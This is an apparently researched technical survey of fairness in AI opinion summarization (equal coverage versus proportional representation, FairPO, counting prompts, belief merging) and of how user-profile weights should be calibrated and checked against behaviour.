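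Suppose 100 people review a kettle, and each makes one point. Of the 80 positive reviewers, 20 say it boils fast, 20 say it looks good, 20 say it is quiet and 20 say it is cheap. Of the 20 negative reviewers, 5 say it leaks, 5 say the lid breaks, 5 say the cord is too short and 5 say the water tastes of plastic.

*Proportional representation* requires the summary to have the same mix of opinions as the reviews, so 80% of its statements should be positive. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes another standard, *equal coverage*, which requires reviews in each group to be equally likely to support a statement in the summary. A group's coverage is the fraction of the summary's statements that each of its reviews supports, averaged over those reviews.

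| Summary | Positive and negative statements | Coverage of positive reviews | Coverage of negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast, good-looking, quiet and cheap, but it leaks" | 80% and 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| "Fast and good-looking, but it leaks and the lid breaks" | 50% and 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Only the first summary is proportional. It doesn't cover the groups equally, as the second does, because three quarters of the unhappy customers had a different complaint. If all 20 negative reviews had said the kettle leaks, the first summary would have met both standards.

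Li and colleagues prefer equal coverage because reviews often repeat one another. If most of the praise concerns one or two features, a proportional summary may have to repeat it. They took 25 summaries of Amazon reviews for which the two measures gave conflicting results and asked people to judge how fair each summary was. The judgements matched equal coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8. However, the judges first had to list the distinct opinions in the reviews, which may have made them pay less attention to how many reviewers held each one.

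Equal coverage has the same weakness as a flat profile, since a reader of the second summary might think customers were evenly divided. Wording such as "Many praise its speed and looks, while a few report leaks or broken lids" could prevent this, but neither standard checks whether "many" and "a few" are accurate.

### Which minorities lose coverage?

Li and colleagues tested thirteen language models and broke down the Amazon results for six of them by which kind of review was in the majority. All six gave positive reviews less than average coverage when most reviews were negative. Five of them also gave negative reviews less than average coverage when most were positive, but usually by a smaller margin. Gemma 2 27B, for example, covered a positive minority 7.6 percentage points less than average and a negative minority only 0.5 points less. A minority's coverage therefore seems to depend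 on what it says as well as on its size.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) used the opinions of 1,000 Americans on tariffs and of another 1,000 on how AI changes their lives. Summaries by 18 models were worse at representing people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also used software to identify unusual opinions, and the average gaps for these were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

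Some of this loss is reasonable. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who used AI to help brew kombucha, and a short summary of 1,000 people's opinions has little room for that. The scores also came from a trained judge model, and they correlated only moderately with human judgments (about 0.48). Both studies tested finished systems, so they can't show whether preference training widened the gaps.

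### How many reviews support each statement?

Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, introduced a measure that counts the reviews behind each statement. For a summary of n statements about m reviews,

prevalence = (1/mn) Σₖ τₖ ρₖ Σᵢ C(xᵢ, yₖ).

C is 1 if review xᵢ supports statement yₖ and 0 if it doesn't, as judged by a model trained to tell whether one text implies another. The other two factors remove uninformative statements. τₖ is 0 if the purchase alone implies the statement, such as "it is a kettle", and ρₖ is 0 if an earlier statement implies it.

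Malon applied the measure to 32 Amazon products with eight reviews each. Summaries written by people scored 0.22 to 0.24, barely better than sentences picked at random from the reviews, which scored 0.18 to 0.19. This means just under two of the eight reviews supported a typical statement in a human summary, compared with about one and a half for a random sentence. A program that kept adding the most widely supported sentence scored 0.47.

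Malon argues that people can't easily remember and count opinions across many reviews. The summary writers, who had only eight reviews to read, may also have chosen a useful detail over a common one. Either way, human summaries are a doubtful standard for judging whether a model reports opinions in proportion. Malon did not test any preference-trained systems.

A summary can score high on prevalence and still be unfair to minority views. The first kettle summary scores 0.17 and the second 0.125, while one that lists only the four points of praise scores 0.20. A model trained to maximise prevalence would learn to drop the complaints. Malon warns that such a summary could miss rare dangers, like a product catching fire, and suggests summarising the negative reviews separately or searching for specific risks.

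### Training a model to cover each group

Preference training can also improve the coverage of minorities if the comparisons reward it. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, developed a version of DPO for this purpose, called FairPO. It makes its own comparisons, without human raters:

1. The model summarises a set of documents, and an automatic score identifies the groups with the most and the least coverage.
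2. The researchers remove some documents from the group with the most coverage, equal to 10% of the whole set, and the model writes a second summary.
3. They restore those documents, remove the same number from the group with the least coverage, and the model writes a third.
4. The summary with the most equal coverage becomes the preferred one, and the summary with the least equal coverage becomes the rejected one.

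If the kettle's positive reviews had the most coverage, the second summary would be based on 70 positive and 20 negative reviews, and the third on 80 positive and 10 negative. Removing reviews makes the summaries differ in balance, which gives DPO a clearer contrast to learn from.

A model could still favour the same group slightly in every summary. FairPO therefore estimates how much recent summaries have over-covered each group (O) and under-covered it (U). For each group, a preferred summary receives the weight

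w = 2 / (1 + (O/U)^(C/τ)).

C is positive if this summary gives the group more than average coverage and negative if it gives less, and τ controls how strongly the weights vary. Suppose negative reviews have recently had twice as much under-coverage as over-coverage, so O/U is 0.5. A preferred summary then gets a weight of 1.33 if it covers them well (C/τ = 1) and 0.67 if it covers them poorly (C/τ = −1). For rejected summaries the formula uses U/O instead, so training most strongly discourages those that would worsen the imbalance. Each summary's final weight is the average over all groups.

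Li and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets. The first had sets of eight Amazon reviews labelled positive, neutral or negative, the second had sets of 20 tweets labelled by political ideology, and the third had sets of 30 tweets for or against a target such as Hillary Clinton. Each dataset provided 1,000 sets for training and 300 for testing, and the summaries were about 50 words long. The table averages the results over the three datasets, and lower numbers mean more equal coverage. "Overall lean" measures whether the summaries as a whole favour the same groups.

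| Model | Imbalance per summary: before | After DPO | After FairPO | Overall lean: before | After DPO | After FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.72 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.39 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 1.03 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.46 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

FairPO reduced the overall lean by 62% to 73%, but reduced the imbalance in individual summaries by only 12% to 21%. The models mostly stopped favouring the same groups every time, but a typical summary remained nearly as unbalanced as before. Removing the weights in a separate test raised the lean from 0.39–0.49 to 0.64–0.76, so the weights account for much of the improvement.

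This study compares the same models before and after preference training. Even ordinary DPO improved both measures when the researchers chose the preference pairs for equal coverage. Preference training therefore doesn't have to suppress minority views, and its effect depends on which summaries are marked as preferred in the training pairs. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) similarly reports that DPO on summaries selected by reranking raised coverage by about 12% and faithfulness by about 8%.

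However, FairPO's training pairs were chosen using the same score that was used to measure its success, so some of the gain may be specific to that score. People compared only 30 pairs of summaries, and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 and ordinary DPO's fairer in 9. They did not compare either method's summaries with those of the original models. An AI judge's ratings showed that FairPO left summary quality about the same.

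FairPO also does less for the rarest groups. It removes documents only from groups that make up more than 10% of the set, because otherwise it could eliminate a group entirely. It therefore never removes tweets expressing a view that appears in only one or two of 20 tweets, or in up to three of 30. Coverage of that view still affects the score used to choose the preferred summary, but the model gets no pairs designed to show the effect of including more or less of it.

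FairPO's broad labels can also hide rare complaints. All 20 negative kettle reviews belong to one group, so a summary can give that group its due coverage by mentioning only the most common complaints. If one customer's kettle caught fire, the summary could omit the fire, because FairPO would have no separate group for that review.

### Asking a model to count opinions first

Prompts can also help a model keep the right proportions without further training. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflected those numbers. The idea comes from psychological research, which found that people reason better about "how many out of 100" than about abstract probabilities.

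The researchers used 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. One third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were split 75/25 in one direction or the other. They judged the summaries by proportional representation. The table, in which lower numbers are fairer, shows what happened when they added the request for counts to a prompt that already said "Let's think step by step".

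| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Under-representation, reviews | 7.76 → 7.98 | 8.03 → 7.78 |
| Under-representation, tweets | 8.67 → 8.40 | 8.87 → 8.36 |
| Gap between summary and input mix, reviews | 25.5 → 30.0 | 27.0 → 28.0 |
| Gap between summary and input mix, tweets | 37.2 → 37.8 | 38.4 → 33.0 |

The change had a better effect on the larger model than on the smaller one in every row, though the larger model's gap for reviews still grew slightly. A caption in the paper describes increases as improvements, but the text treats lower values as fairer. In one example, the 70B model counted before summarising, as instructed, while the 8B model summarised without counting. The same prompt reduced under-representation by 1% to 5% in three GPT models.

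Asking the models for counts, with no other instruction, slightly increased under-representation in all five models for reviews and in four of the five for tweets. The fairest summaries came from prompts that gave the models the true counts. Supplying the counts would matter even more with hundreds of reviews, because models count long lists poorly.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested how fairly 13 models summarised sets of news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. Mid-sized models were often fairer than the largest ones, and prompts meant to reduce bias helped some models but not others. Neither of these studies compared models before and after preference training.

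### Combining opinions before writing

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separate combining opinions from writing the summary. They used critics' film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model first recorded whether each review was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. A mathematical procedure called belief merging then looked for the set of verdicts that disagreed least with the reviews taken together. If several sets tied, it averaged them. Finally, a language model put each verdict into words and combined these statements into a summary.

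The researchers compared this with Fusion-of-N, in which the model reads all the reviews and combines them as it writes. GPT-4.1 scored each summary from 1 to 10 on how accurately it reflected how common each opinion was:

| Model that wrote the summary | Combining while writing | Merging first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.31 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.87 | 6.80 |
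| Qwen3 14B | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| GPT-5 | 6.83 | 6.23 |

Merging first greatly raised the two Llama models' scores, barely changed the Qwen models' scores and lowered GPT-5's. GPT-5's score for showing where critics disagreed also fell, from 6.66 to 5.13. Part of the Llama models' gain probably came from having a much larger model process the reviews for them. On their own, they sometimes produced incomplete or unusable summaries. All of these models had already finished training, so the comparison isolates the effect of merging, not preference training.

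Whether merging opinions protects a minority view depends on how the procedure measures disagreement. Suppose 80 critics like a film's plot and 20 dislike it. If the procedure minimises the number of critics who disagree, the result is "positive", because 20 critics disagree with that verdict and 80 would disagree with "negative". This under-weights the minority, whose view disappears. If the procedure instead minimises the largest disagreement with any one critic, "positive" and "negative" tie and average to "mixed". This over-weights the minority, because a 50/50 split would give the same result.

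### When a system reads only some of the reviews

A minority view can also disappear before the model starts writing, because many systems retrieve only the few reviews that best match a user's question. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing reviews whose mix of sentiment matches that of the whole collection. The method places opinions on a seven-step scale and treats replacing a very positive review with a very negative one as six times as bad as an error of one step. On three collections of reviews and forum posts, the best version of the method for each collection reduced the mismatch by 43% to 80% compared with ordinary retrieval.

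Five AI judges compared answers based on five retrieved documents. One version of WARP beat ordinary retrieval in 51 cases and lost in 8, but tied in the other 97. It led a method that simply selects varied opinions by 8 percentage points when the judges assessed whether answers showed how common each view was, but the two methods were about equal when the judges assessed only whether they mentioned every view.

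A small selection also limits how proportionate a summary can be. Five kettle reviews can match the 80/20 split with four positive reviews and one negative. But there are four complaints, each from 5% of customers, so the one negative review will leave out at least three of them.

### Choosing a group's statement by vote

Some systems look for a single statement that a whole group can accept. One of them, the Habermas machine, uses a language model to write candidate statements from the members' opinions. As *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains, a reward model then predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system holds a simulated election. An ordinary reward model gives majority and minority raters one shared score, whereas this one makes separate predictions for each person.

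*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, can still override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. In earlier tests of the machine, minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average, but that doesn't protect the minority in any particular group.

One proposed guarantee is the proportional veto core. A group with 20% of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of candidate statements to it and that set makes up more than 80% of the candidates. For a group with 30% of the voters, the threshold is 70%. If the unhappy 20% of kettle owners all ranked the same 85 of 100 candidates above "customers love this kettle", they could block it, but not if they agreed on only 70.

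In simulations with preferences generated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this guarantee. Statements a language model wrote to find common ground usually came close to meeting it, but did much worse when the model wasn't suited to the population. These tests did not examine preference training. The guarantee also depends on the model that writes the candidate statements, because a minority can block a bad statement only if the model produces enough alternatives that its members prefer.

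## Should a profile's weights match how often a person does something?

Calling a profile weight too high or too low assumes that it should match the category's share of the user's history. That is a sensible default for describing behaviour, but a profile may also help a system choose recommendations or keep the user safe, and those uses may need different weights. The evidence on this question consists of arguments, research on recommender systems and tests of finished language models, so none of it shows what preference training changes.

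### The case for proportion

Anyone with the history can check a proportional profile. If it gives chess 5% and the user watched 5 chess videos out of 100, people can only dispute how the videos were categorised. Proportional weights also don't require guessing at motives. "44 of 98 plays were Latin music" is true whether the listener loves the music, teaches a dance class or puts it on for a flatmate.

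Proportional weights also stop a main interest from crowding out smaller ones, the chief concern of Steck's 2018 Netflix paper. Suppose someone watches 70% romance and 30% action, and a system has no other information about them. If it always predicts romance, it is right 70% of the time. If it predicts romance 70% of the time and action 30%, it is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A system trained for accuracy will therefore learn to recommend only romance.

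Information about individual films may not change this. Steck estimated from a public dataset that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. This viewer is 2.33 times as likely to want romance as action, so even the tenth romance film ranks above the top action film. On a shared account, the films that the less active person prefers can be ranked too low in the same way.

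A proportional list can also result from maximising the expected value of the best film on it. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers a viewer with the same 70/30 tastes who will watch only one film from a list. Films in the genre the viewer wants have exponentially distributed values, and the others are worth nothing. The kth film of the wanted genre therefore raises the expected value of the best one by 1/k times the average. Weighted by the viewer's tastes, the first romance film adds 0.7, the second 0.35 and the third 0.23, while the first action film adds 0.3 and the second 0.15. Choosing the film that adds the most, ten times over, gives seven romance films and three action films, which matches the viewer's tastes.

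The result depends on its assumptions. If values were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the same procedure would pick six romance films and four action films. If the viewer were going to watch the whole list, the best list would be all romance.

There is little evidence on whether people like proportional recommendations. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach surveyed 53 papers and found that 88% relied on recorded data and only one reported a test in a live service. That test matched recommendations to each user's past mix of popular and obscure items, and it promoted less popular items without lowering the click rate. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach also warn that average results can hide users for whom calibration makes recommendations worse.

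### When frequency misleads

In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant use a person's email, photos and other Google data. Woodward (2026) warned in the launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, that hundreds of photos of someone at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that they love golf, when they don't love golf and are there because they love their son.

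Weights that match frequency can give an accurate description, such as "often at a golf course". The mistake is to turn that into "loves golf". A recommender that treats frequent activities as favourites would make this mistake and suggest golf clubs, and more photos would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

Google's accompanying paper, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), gives similar examples. Someone buys heavy metal tickets as a birthday present for a brother, or buys the first book in a series and returns it the next day. On a shared household account, the system may mistake a relative's tastes for the user's. Users can correct Gemini, but Venkatachary acknowledges that it sometimes overlooks corrections and might, for example, suggest a steakhouse a week after someone said they don't usually eat steak.

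Old interests cause a different problem. Lin, Mansoury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static Calibration*, describe a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then about a year mainly on historical novels and the last two years on science fiction. Steck's formula allows recent items to count for more. One way to do this is to give each book a weight that halves after a fixed period, called a half-life. If the reader always read at the same rate, the shares would be:

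| Weighting | Spy thrillers | Historical novels | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All books equal | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Half-life of five years | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Half-life of one year | 12% | 13% | 75% |

All three rows are proportional to something, and the reading record alone isn't enough to determine which is best. So proportion is easy to check only after someone has chosen the period and the weighting.

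Tastes can also change quickly. In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), 160 people rated their preferences repeatedly over 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience, each person listed six preferences that it might affect. After 17.5% of these experiences, two to five of those six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

The researchers then tested 25 language models on simulated users whose preferences sometimes changed after a life event. The models chose among five replies, and the best model was right 52.8% of the time. When a preference had changed, all 25 models picked the reply that matched the old preference more often than they would have if their mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong replies. The new preference came up more often than the old one in about two thirds of the histories that the researchers could compare, so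 counting how often each came up would often have given the right answer. But the models' choices hardly depended on these counts.

People may also want more of something than their history suggests, like the Deezer listener who loved carioca funk but didn't know how to find good tracks. *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022), a study of podcast recommendations, raises the same concern that systems optimising for clicks and streams may neglect what users aspire to. Steck suggests mixing the user's shares with a small allowance for every genre. With ten genres and a 10% allowance split equally, the 70/30 viewer would get 64% romance, 28% action and 1% of each of the other eight. This gives the viewer a chance to discover other genres, but it can't identify which rare genre they love, so the system has to ask them.

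### Rare facts that matter a great deal

A user may mention a severe allergy only once in years of messages. *CURATe* (2024) builds test questions around this kind of fact. In one, a user with a severe shellfish allergy asks whether to try paella with a sister who loves seafood, Spanish cuisine and rice dishes. Simply counting the facts for and against favours the paella three to one.

A better way to decide what to mention is to multiply the chance that a fact will be relevant to a request by the cost of missing it:

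| Fact | Chance of being relevant | Cost of missing it | Value of mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe allergy | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Everyday taste | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

The allergy is worth four times as much as the taste, although it is relevant 25 times less often. It would remain the more valuable fact as long as missing it did more than 25 times as much harm as missing the taste. A fact's share of the history is not the same as how often it is relevant, and the history doesn't record the harm of missing it. Someone has to judge that harm, and a developer who can set the values freely could justify almost any profile.

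An assistant that leaves the allergy out of the profile and looks it up when needed may miss it, because such systems usually search for past conversations that resemble the request, and important facts often come up in conversations about something else. For example, a user's age matters to a request for a workout routine, and their religion may matter to a request for nacho toppings. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,936 requests. On the 895 hardest, which depended on age, location, or religion and culture, an ordinary search put a relevant conversation in its top five results 0.7% of the time, and the best system did so 3.2% of the time. The researchers hid the facts in the conversations least similar to the request, so searches of ordinary histories should do better.

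An assistant may not act on a fact even when it remembers it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, give the example of a user who asks for help with an email that mentions a peanut allergy. Later the user asks for a Thai dish, and the assistant suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts. The researchers tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of simulated users, first asking about each preference directly and then setting a task it should affect. The best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of the preferences they could recall, and the rate was lowest for health facts.

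The researchers also examined 722 cases in which one memory system, Mem0, recalled a preference but failed to act on it. They gave the model the original conversation and, separately, a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". At least one of these fixed the answer in 84% of cases, and in more than half of the 722, only the plain statement did. This supports writing serious facts into the profile in plain words, however rarely they come up.

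### Different weights for different uses

A description of behaviour should weight each activity in proportion to how often the person does it, because its reader wants to know what the person does. A ranking of recommendations can reasonably depart from those proportions to favour recent interests, leave room for discovery or allow for how many items the person will choose. For safety, the weight should depend on how likely a detail is to be relevant and how harmful a mistake would be, so frequency hardly matters.

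One set of weights can't serve all three purposes, so a single profile that has to serve them all should label anything it doesn't weight by frequency. For the viewer with 100 videos, it could read: "Mostly cooking (60 of 100 viewings), then football (25), travel (10) and chess (5). Has asked for more travel. Included for safety, not frequency: a severe peanut allergy, mentioned once." A reader can check the counts and see why the other two facts are there. Opinion summaries that aim for equal coverage need a similar label.

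Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a study in which 500 people received film recommendations adjusted to give less popular and low-budget films a fairer chance. Participants reported noticing the improvement only when an explanation pointed it out. Two smaller studies, with 56 and 40 participants, had mixed results on whether people notice unprompted when the popularity of the music recommended to them changes.

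### Knowing when to use a preference

A profile can weight an interest correctly and still lead to a bad answer if the assistant brings up that interest at the wrong time. Venkatachary calls this "tunnel vision". Someone who likes coffee shops asks Gemini to plan a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. Someone with a marathon coming up asks what socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks. An email about a user's job can lead Gemini to tailor its answers to a software engineer. Google's paper lists this as a known problem but doesn't report how often it happens.

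*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests models for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing with the user against the facts, and giving similar answers to different questions. Its 1,700 test cases are based on long conversations involving 20 people. In one case, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, and any mention of cooking would count against the model.

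The researchers tested six language models with and without memory of the user. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, where higher scores are better:

| Test | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU, a more elaborate memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
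| Resists false claims | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Varies its answers | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Overall | 83.1 | 56.0 | 40.5 |

The comparison itself explains part of the drop. A model without memory can hardly mention irrelevant personal details, and answers tailored to one person will resemble one another. The drop in resistance to false claims is harder to excuse, because knowing about a user shouldn't make a model less accurate.

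Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved material even when none of it was relevant, and that the models gave it more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or condensing the memories helped only partly. The methods that raised the OP-Bench score most, by up to 20.0%, often lowered performance on a separate test of useful memory, by up to 8.5%.

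This kind of misuse affects whether a minor interest belongs in a profile at all. Suppose chess is relevant to 5% of a user's requests, and an irrelevant mention of it does as much harm as a relevant one does good. If the assistant brings up chess in more than about one in 19 of the other requests, the user would be better off without it in the profile.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a preference should guide their answer. Each of its 1,227 pairs has one preference, one request and two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. In one pair, a user at a market asks which coffee to buy, and the model knows they drink only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. In the first situation they can afford it, but in the second they have only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 recommended the hand-poured coffee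 in the first situation. In the second, it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee later at another shop.

When the eight models wrote their own answers, they handled both situations correctly in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs and used the preference both times in 71.0% to 92.0%. They did better when choosing from four ready-made replies, with success rates of 23.6% to 66.4%, though the two tests were scored differently. The researchers excluded written answers that offered one option for each situation without choosing between them. Such answers might still be useful, so the low scores don't mean that every other answer would have failed the user.

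Changing the profile weight could not solve this problem, because the preference is equally true and strong in both situations. Filtering by topic doesn't solve it either, since a filter that checked whether the preference was relevant to the request let it through in both situations in 98.6% of pairs. Clearer instructions, which told models that a preference can be true without applying, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate for written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%, but the model still used the preference in both situations in 54.0% of pairs.

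## How can a profile be checked against behaviour?

Most profiles are prose, so a researcher has to turn the words into weights before comparing them with the record. The whole check has five steps:

1. Fix the categories, the period and the unit of counting.
2. Compute each category's share of the history.
3. Extract a weight for each category from the profile.
4. Measure the distance between the weights and the shares.
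5. Report the errors separately for rare and common categories.

Most of the published methods deal with recommendation lists, whose items are easy to count, and applying the full procedure to prose is still largely a proposal. (For summaries of many people's opinions, Malon's prevalence measure does part of the job by counting the reviews behind each statement.)

### Counting the shares

It is best to choose how to count the behaviour before reading the profile. One listener's 98 plays were 45% Latin music by one count and had no Latin category by another, so choosing the count afterwards could make the same profile look good or bad.

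The usual units for measuring behaviour are events, time and distinct items. Suppose the video viewer's 60 cooking viewings were 12 programmes watched five times each, while every other viewing was of something new. Cooking then makes up 60% of events but only 12 of the 52 distinct items, or 23%, while chess rises from 5% of events to 10% of distinct items. Events suit a profile that describes habits. Distinct items are safer for inferring tastes, because they count a repeated song only once, so it is less likely to be mistaken for a love of the whole genre.

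When a user's tastes change, it matters which period of their history is used. Lin et al. split each history into chronological segments and test which combination gives the best recommendations, instead of assuming that the full history is the right baseline.

The standard formula for the shares comes from Steck's 2018 paper on calibrated recommendation. For user u and category g,

p(g|u) = Σ w(u,i) · p(g|i) / Σ w(u,i).

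Both sums run over every item i in the history. The term p(g|i) is the fraction of item i that belongs to category g, such as one half for a programme that is both cooking and travel. The weight w(u,i) is 1 for a plain count, the number of minutes for a count by time, or a number that is smaller for older viewings.

The denominator is easy to get wrong. In *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems*, Corrêa da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues (2025) give an example of three films that a user rated 5, 4 and 4. They divide each genre's total by the summed ratings of only the films in that genre. Comedy gets 2.5/5 = 0.50, adventure 3.5/9 = 0.39 and crime 1/4 = 0.25, and the five genres add up to 2.01. With Steck's denominator, which is 13 for every genre, comedy gets 0.19, adventure 0.27 and crime 0.08, and the five genres add up to 1. The first calculation puts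 comedy ahead of adventure, although adventure has the larger total, and triples the figure for crime. A profile calculated this way can therefore over-weight a rare category before a model generates any text. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach print a similar denominator in their survey, but also report a benchmark in which properly normalised shares improved both accuracy and calibration.

### Turning prose into weights

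One way to extract weights is to give a language model the profile without the history and have it divide 100 points among the listed categories and an "other" option. Asking the model that wrote the profile for the shares is a different test, because that model can answer from the history. If it correctly states 60/25/10/5, but a model reading only the profile recovers 25/25/25/25, then the proportions were lost in the writing.

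Stated percentages are least stable for rare categories. In a study of airport choices, Huang and colleagues found that each model's favourite destinations settled quickly, but the number of destinations given any probability grew with repeated answers. For travellers leaving Indianapolis, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model included 19 airports in a single answer and 32 across 20 answers, while an 8-billion-parameter version included 29 in a single answer and 100 across 20. A researcher should therefore repeat the question, shuffle the order of the categories each time, and average the answers. This doesn't remove consistent errors, however, since a model might interpret "some travel" as 25% every time.

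Another option is to read the model's internal scores, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *SPECTRA*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the category shares of a user's future activity. They then asked it a yes/no question about each category and converted the gaps between its "yes" and "no" scores into shares. On film data, the mismatch between these shares and what users went on to watch was 38% lower than for a list the same model generated directly.

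But the predicted shares were still too even across genres. The least common third of genres made up 9.7% of later viewing, but the method predicted 23.9%. It under-predicted drama, a very common genre, by 7.9 percentage points. If a researcher used such a method to read a profile, an apparent over-weighting of chess could come from the measurement.

Human readers give the closest measure of what a profile communicates. They see the profile but not the history, and divide 100 points by the same procedure. But they disagree with each other, and when German students put a number on "occasionally", the standard deviation was 12 points. With that much spread, averaging 9 readers would give a standard error of 4 points, and averaging 36 would give 2, which is still large next to a share of 5%.

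A researcher can also measure what a recommender does with the profile. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, added one sentence to a film profile, asking for more or less of something such as mystery films. They then ranked 100 films, half of which fitted the description, and measured the chance that a fitting film ranked above one that didn't fit. The table shows the change in that chance, in percentage points:

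| How the system ranked films | "Show more" | "Does not want" |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scored each film | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| Similarity between the texts' embeddings | +6.4 | +4.7 |

When films were ranked using embeddings, saying that a user did not want mystery films moved them up the ranking. The ranking apparently reflected the mention of mystery but not the negation. A recommender of this kind would probably also rank chess higher for a user who "hardly ever watches chess", so it would be a poor way to measure weights.

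It would make sense to try any method first on a profile that states its numbers, such as "60% cooking, 25% football, 10% travel and 5% chess". If the method returns 40%, 27%, 18% and 15%, the method itself is flattening the weights.

### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is total variation distance, which is the fraction of weight that would have to move to make the two distributions match. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between them.

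Steck used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead:

C(p, q) = Σ p(g|u) · log[p(g|u) / q̃(g|u)].

Here p is the user's shares and q is the category mix of the recommendations. Steck calculates q with the same formula as p, except that the sums run over the recommended items and the weights can be higher for those near the top of the list. For a written profile, q would be the extracted weights.

If q were zero for a category the user does watch, the divergence would be infinite. Steck therefore mixes in a little of the user's own shares, which is called smoothing:

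q̃(g|u) = (1 − α) · q(g|u) + α · p(g|u), with α = 0.01.

Take the viewer with shares of 60/25/10/5 and two faulty profiles. One weights all four interests equally, and the other gives cooking 70%, football 30% and the rest nothing. The divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms:

| Measure | Equal weights (25/25/25/25) | Two interests (70/30/0/0) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.15 |
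| Kullback–Leibler, α = 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Kullback–Leibler, α = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Hellinger | 0.30 | 0.28 |

By total variation, the equal profile is more than twice as bad as the one that omits travel and chess, because it misplaces 35 points of weight instead of 15. Kullback–Leibler divergence with Steck's smoothing reverses the order and scores the profile with the omissions as worse. Each missing category adds its share times ln(1/α), which is 4.6 here, so omitting travel and chess adds 0.69. The terms for cooking and football subtract 0.14.

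This reversal depends on the smoothing. With α at 0.1, the penalty for a missing category is half as large, and the two-interest profile scores better again. Researchers should therefore report both total variation and the divergence, state the value of α, and list the missing categories.

Steck chose the divergence because it is sensitive to errors in small categories. If a genre's share is 2% and its weight is 1%, the divergence is about 20 times larger than for a share of 50% and a weight of 49%, although total variation is 0.01 in both cases. But the divergence mainly penalises giving a category too little weight. In the equal profile, chess has five times its proper weight, yet its term in the sum is −0.08, and the penalty comes from the weight that cooking lost. The total can't show which category a profile over-weights, so the check still needs the ratio of weight to share for each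 category.

Later researchers have tried many alternatives. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach report that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also widely used. It compares both distributions with their average and needs no smoothing. Other researchers have used the earth mover's distance, which measures the "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other. If someone decides how far apart the genres are, this measure could count confusing rap with trap as a smaller mistake than confusing rap with opera.

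A measure that works well for choosing films can still be a bad way to judge a profile. One benchmark compared 57 measures on film recommendations, and the same four did best across its datasets. Corrêa da Silva and colleagues define one of the four, Vicis Emanon2, as the sum of ((p − q) / min(p, q))² over the categories. The sum is infinite when a profile omits an interest. With Steck's smoothing, every omission adds 99², or 9,801, whether the missing interest has a share of 1% or 25%.

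Steck designed the divergence for re-ranking. The system picks the list I that maximises

(1 − λ) · s(I) − λ · C(p, q(I)),

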